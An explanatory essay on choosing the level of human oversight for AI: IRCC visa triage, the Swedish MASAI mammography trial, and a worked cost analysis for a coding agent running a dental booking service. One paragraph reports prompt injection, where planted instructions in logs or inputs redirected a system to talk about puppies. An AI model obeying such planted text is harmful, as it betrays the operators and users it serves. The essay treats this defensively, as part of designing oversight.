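Suppose 1,000 people apply and officers would refuse 200 of them. If the software removes 400 easy cases, officers fully review the other 600 and still refuse 200. The refusal rate they see rises from 20% to 33%, although the applicants are the same, and they may start to expect to find a reason to refuse. IRCC trains officers to understand that an application need not be refused just because it wasn't approved automatically. The message is right, but the training doesn't show whether officers act on it.

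Rules learned from past decisions can also do harm. If officers once refused people from a certain region too readily, rules learned from those files will class more of its applicants as non-routine. Those applicants will wait longer and face closer scrutiny, even though the software has refused nobody. IRCC reviews its rules for bias before using them, but its check on automatic approvals cannot reveal this, because the people affected are not among those approved automatically.

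IRCC could look for these problems directly:

- A second officer could decide a random sample of refused applications again without seeing the first verdict.
- Routine and complex applications could go into one queue, with the software's label visible to only half of the officers. If the officers who see "complex" refuse more of the same kind of application, the label is influencing them.
- Among applicants whom officers eventually approve, analysts could compare how many from each region the software had classed as routine.

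Outsiders can hardly run these tests. For *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, Nalbandian (2021) contacted 198 people on LinkedIn to ask how IRCC used AI, and 89% did not agree to an interview. IRCC has published much more since then, but the rules and files remain inside the department.

Even if software never recommends refusal, AI can still work against an applicant. IRCC uses another tool to find patterns in confirmed fraud cases and then pick out new applications for extra verification. IRCC does not pass the tool's output directly to the officers who decide, and it has a two-step process to keep them from refusing someone just because a system flagged the file. An officer may still guess why a file has had extra checks, so these applications belong in the sample of refusals too.

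### Breast screening in Sweden

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's images, but many countries have too few radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether screening programs could use an AI system's risk score to decide which images need a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to either AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7% of the total.

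The software also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. To limit anchoring, radiologists were to read the images first and switch the marks on at the end (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). They could see the score from the start. The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists, so that they would raise fewer false alarms over low-risk images and miss fewer cancers in high-risk ones.

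A screening method can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers. Screening did not detect these cancers, and doctors diagnose them before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the result. The table combines both papers and takes its interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

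| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
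| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

The researchers had also stated a limit on harm, as the fifth step of the procedure requires. They would count AI-supported reading as no worse than the usual method only if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher, and the upper end of that range is just within the limit. Lund University announced the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial, but the difference of 11 cancers could be due to chance.

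The gain in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but harder to interpret. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the woman, and finding more of these raises sensitivity without helping anyone. It is reassuring that the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade early cancers than the other group, but Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

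In the trial, a radiologist acted as validator for every woman. The software decided only whether a second radiologist would also read the examination, so an examination scored too low lost its second reading but still got the first. The 342 examinations that the software failed to process went to the usual double reading.

The radiologists had instructions to recall women whose images the software had placed in the extra-high-risk group, roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these 655 cases. Recalling all of them would have sent about 400 more women for further tests, increasing recalls by over a third.

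The trial is much better evidence than the small reading experiments, because it took place in ordinary screening and followed the women for two years. But it compared two whole procedures, so its results can't be used to separate the effects of the score, the marks and the number of readers. The radiologists also knew which group each woman was in.

It also tested one AI system with one make of mammography machine in one part of Sweden. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, estimates that the accuracy of AI working alone in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Other programmes should therefore run their own tests.

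Many Swedish regions have started to introduce the method. At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so it did not test the tempting next step of having no radiologist read those with the lowest scores. A programme could get a first estimate of how many cancers this would miss by counting, in its own records, the cancers that single readers found among images with low scores.

### A coding agent that can change a live service

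Suppose a company runs an online appointment service for dental clinics and lets a coding agent work on it. The agent can read code and logs, edit code, deploy new versions to the clinics and delete old data. The numbers in this example are assumptions.

| Action | Times a week | What a mistake does | Can the company undo it? | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 5,000 | Exposes passwords or patients' data | No, once the data has left | Controller: the agent can open code and anonymised logs, but no patient records |
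| Editing | 400 | Puts a fault into a copy that no clinic uses | Yes, from the version history | Auditor: an engineer reads 20 edits a week, and tests run on all of them |
| Deploying | 20 | Clinics lose or double-book appointments | Partly | Validator for each deployment; controller who limits it to 5% of clinics at first |
| Deleting data | 2 | Destroys appointment records | Only from a backup | A person does it; the agent may only propose it |

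Even reading a log is risky, because it can contain text that an attacker wrote for the agent to obey. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners about AI in software. One of them, who works on defence surveillance, described an internal test in which planted instructions made a system talk about puppies instead of ships. The only remedy was a full reset, which also erased everything the system had learned. The dental company therefore limits what the agent can open, so that a successful attacker could steal little.

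For edits, the company relies mostly on automatic tests. A telecoms architect in the same interviews argued that different AIs should write the tests and the code. If one AI writes both and gets wrong what the booking page should do, its test will probably contain the same mistake, and the faulty page will pass.

Choosing the level of human involvement for deployments requires a calculation. Suppose one deployment in 20 has a serious fault, which costs €4,000 if it reaches every clinic. An engineer paid €80 an hour takes half an hour to review a deployment and catches 60% of the faults. Starting each release with 5% of clinics costs €100 a week and reveals 70% of the faults before they spread. Each fault revealed this way costs €200.

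| Arrangement | Expected harm a week | Cost a week |
|---|---|---|
| No check | €4,000 | €0 |
| Engineer approves each deployment | €1,600 | €800 |
| Release to 5% of clinics first | €1,340 | €100 |
| Both | €536 | €900 |

If the company has set its limit at €1,000 of harm a week, it needs both checks. With a limit of €1,500, the staged release would be enough, and the engineer could do something else. The figures leave out good deployments that the engineer wrongly blocks. They also hold only if the staged release reveals the faults she missed as reliably as it reveals other faults. If it revealed only 40% of the faults she missed, the expected harm would be €992 a week, barely within the €1,000 limit.

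Deletions are rare, but a single mistake could do enormous harm. If one deletion in 1,000 destroyed the wrong records beyond recovery, at a cost of €500,000, two deletions a week would add €1,000 to the expected weekly harm, as much as the whole limit for deployments. A person can test the backup and run the command in 15 minutes, so handling both deletions costs €40 a week. If the company also kept deleted records for 30 days, it could reverse a mistake within that time, and an auditor might be enough.

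The agent has no access to the backups. No saving in the example could justify the risk of losing both the data and the backups, so for this action the procedure ends with "do not deploy".

The four actions can overlap. An edit can contain a command that deletes a table when deployed, and a tired engineer may approve the edit as an ordinary update. The company should therefore classify actions by their effects. An automatic check can hold any deployment that would remove data and send it through the deletion procedure.

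### When to loosen and when to tighten

Suppose 12 of the 20 weekly deployments change only text or layout, and the company wants to stop approving these one by one. It decides in advance to do so after 300 consecutive deployments of this kind without a serious fault, which would make it about 95% confident that fewer than 1% have one. At 12 a week, this takes 25 weeks.

The count has to include faults that clinics report after release, because the engineer misses some. If the 300 checked cases succeed, she becomes an auditor for text and layout, reading three of the 12 each week after they go live. This saves four and a half hours a week, or €360. She still approves the other eight deployments before release, because the 300 cases provide no evidence about changes to the booking system.

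Tightening oversight should be much faster than loosening it. If a layout change stops clinics from taking bookings, all deployments of that kind go back to requiring approval the same day, before anyone knows the cause. If this proves unnecessary, the company loses a few hours of an engineer's time, but waiting for an explanation could let the same fault happen again.

If every incident adds a permanent approval, human involvement will only grow, and engineers will eventually face so many requests that they stop reading them. Each emergency measure therefore needs a condition for ending it, such as a known cause and another hundred clean deployments. The lasting fix may not involve approval. If the layout change broke bookings because it hid a button, a test that clicks the button will work better than another approval.

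How quickly an organisation can reduce human involvement depends on how soon mistakes become visible. The dental company hears about a broken booking page within hours. A screening programme has to wait two years to count interval cancers, so it should change one thing at a time and monitor recalls and detected cancers in the meantime.

Evidence about one version of a model may not apply to the next. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a system that scores mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. Under MASAI's rule, more of those cancers would have had two readers. The share did not improve for interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%), which supports testing each new version on the outcome that matters most.

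If the dental company restarts its count with each version and the agent's developer releases a new model every three months, a count that takes 25 weeks never finishes. After 13 weeks, the company has 156 checked deployments, which is only enough to be confident that fewer than about 2% are faulty. It can accept that weaker assurance if a faulty layout does little harm, or keep the old version in service until the count is complete. The company should also run each new version on past tasks where it already knows what can go wrong.

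A new use calls for reassessment even if the model stays the same. A consultant on underwater vehicles told Bosch and colleagues that engineers had extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. The engineers were therefore relying on evidence about a simpler task. In a later test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop, which worked.

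### From approving to supervising

Many practitioners interviewed in March and April 2026 expected organisations to move from approving AI outputs to monitoring systems that act by themselves and intervening occasionally. This move was still exceptional, and approval before action was the normal arrangement. The underwater vehicle consultant wanted people in the loop at the start, and thought organisations could then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

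Several interviewees reported that AI produces work faster than people can check it. In the dental example, the staged release prevents more harm than the engineer does and costs an eighth as much.

But Bosch and colleagues argue against treating the move as progress in itself. They had earlier described AI adoption as a five-step ladder, but gave up that model after hearing how differently organisations work. Their new scale for human oversight has five levels, from no systematic review to people setting only the aims and limits. They stress that higher levels are "not inherently better", because the right level depends on what the organisation lets the AI do and how well it can check the results.

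One danger is that an AI system's authority grows faster than the evidence that it is safe. An architect of driver assistance systems, whose target is one failure in 100 million hours, said that methods to demonstrate this reliability do not yet exist. At a national digital service, about 94% of development staff used generative AI daily while managers were still writing the policies. Moving these staff from approving the AI's work to supervising it would give the AI more freedom without any new evidence that it is safe.

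An organisation may also run out of people who can supervise AI. A practitioner in financial analytics said that AI makes experienced engineers more productive and junior ones less effective, because juniors cannot yet tell good output from bad. If companies respond by hiring fewer juniors, they will have fewer experienced engineers in ten years. No interviewee described an organisation with a fully managed plan for this.

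Some decisions should keep the same level of human involvement regardless of test results. The law in the defence practitioner's country requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions, so his organisation cannot move to supervision by showing that its system is accurate.

Keeping human approval also needs a justification. One bank requires a person in the loop for every AI system, although none of its AI takes action on its own. The interviewee admitted that this slows the bank down, but said it deliberately accepts the delay to lower its risk. That delay may be justified for loan decisions but not for meeting notes.

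The interviews are good evidence of what experienced people expect, but not of whether supervision works. Bosch and colleagues interviewed only 18 people, some from their own networks, and they offer their main claim, that an AI's authority should match the organisation's ability to check it, as a hypothesis for others to test. Before changing anything, the dental company can plant faulty deployments in a copy of its service and compare how many its engineers catch when they must approve each deployment with how many they catch as supervisors who only watch the alarms. If they catch too few as supervisors to keep harm within the limit, they should keep approving each deployment.
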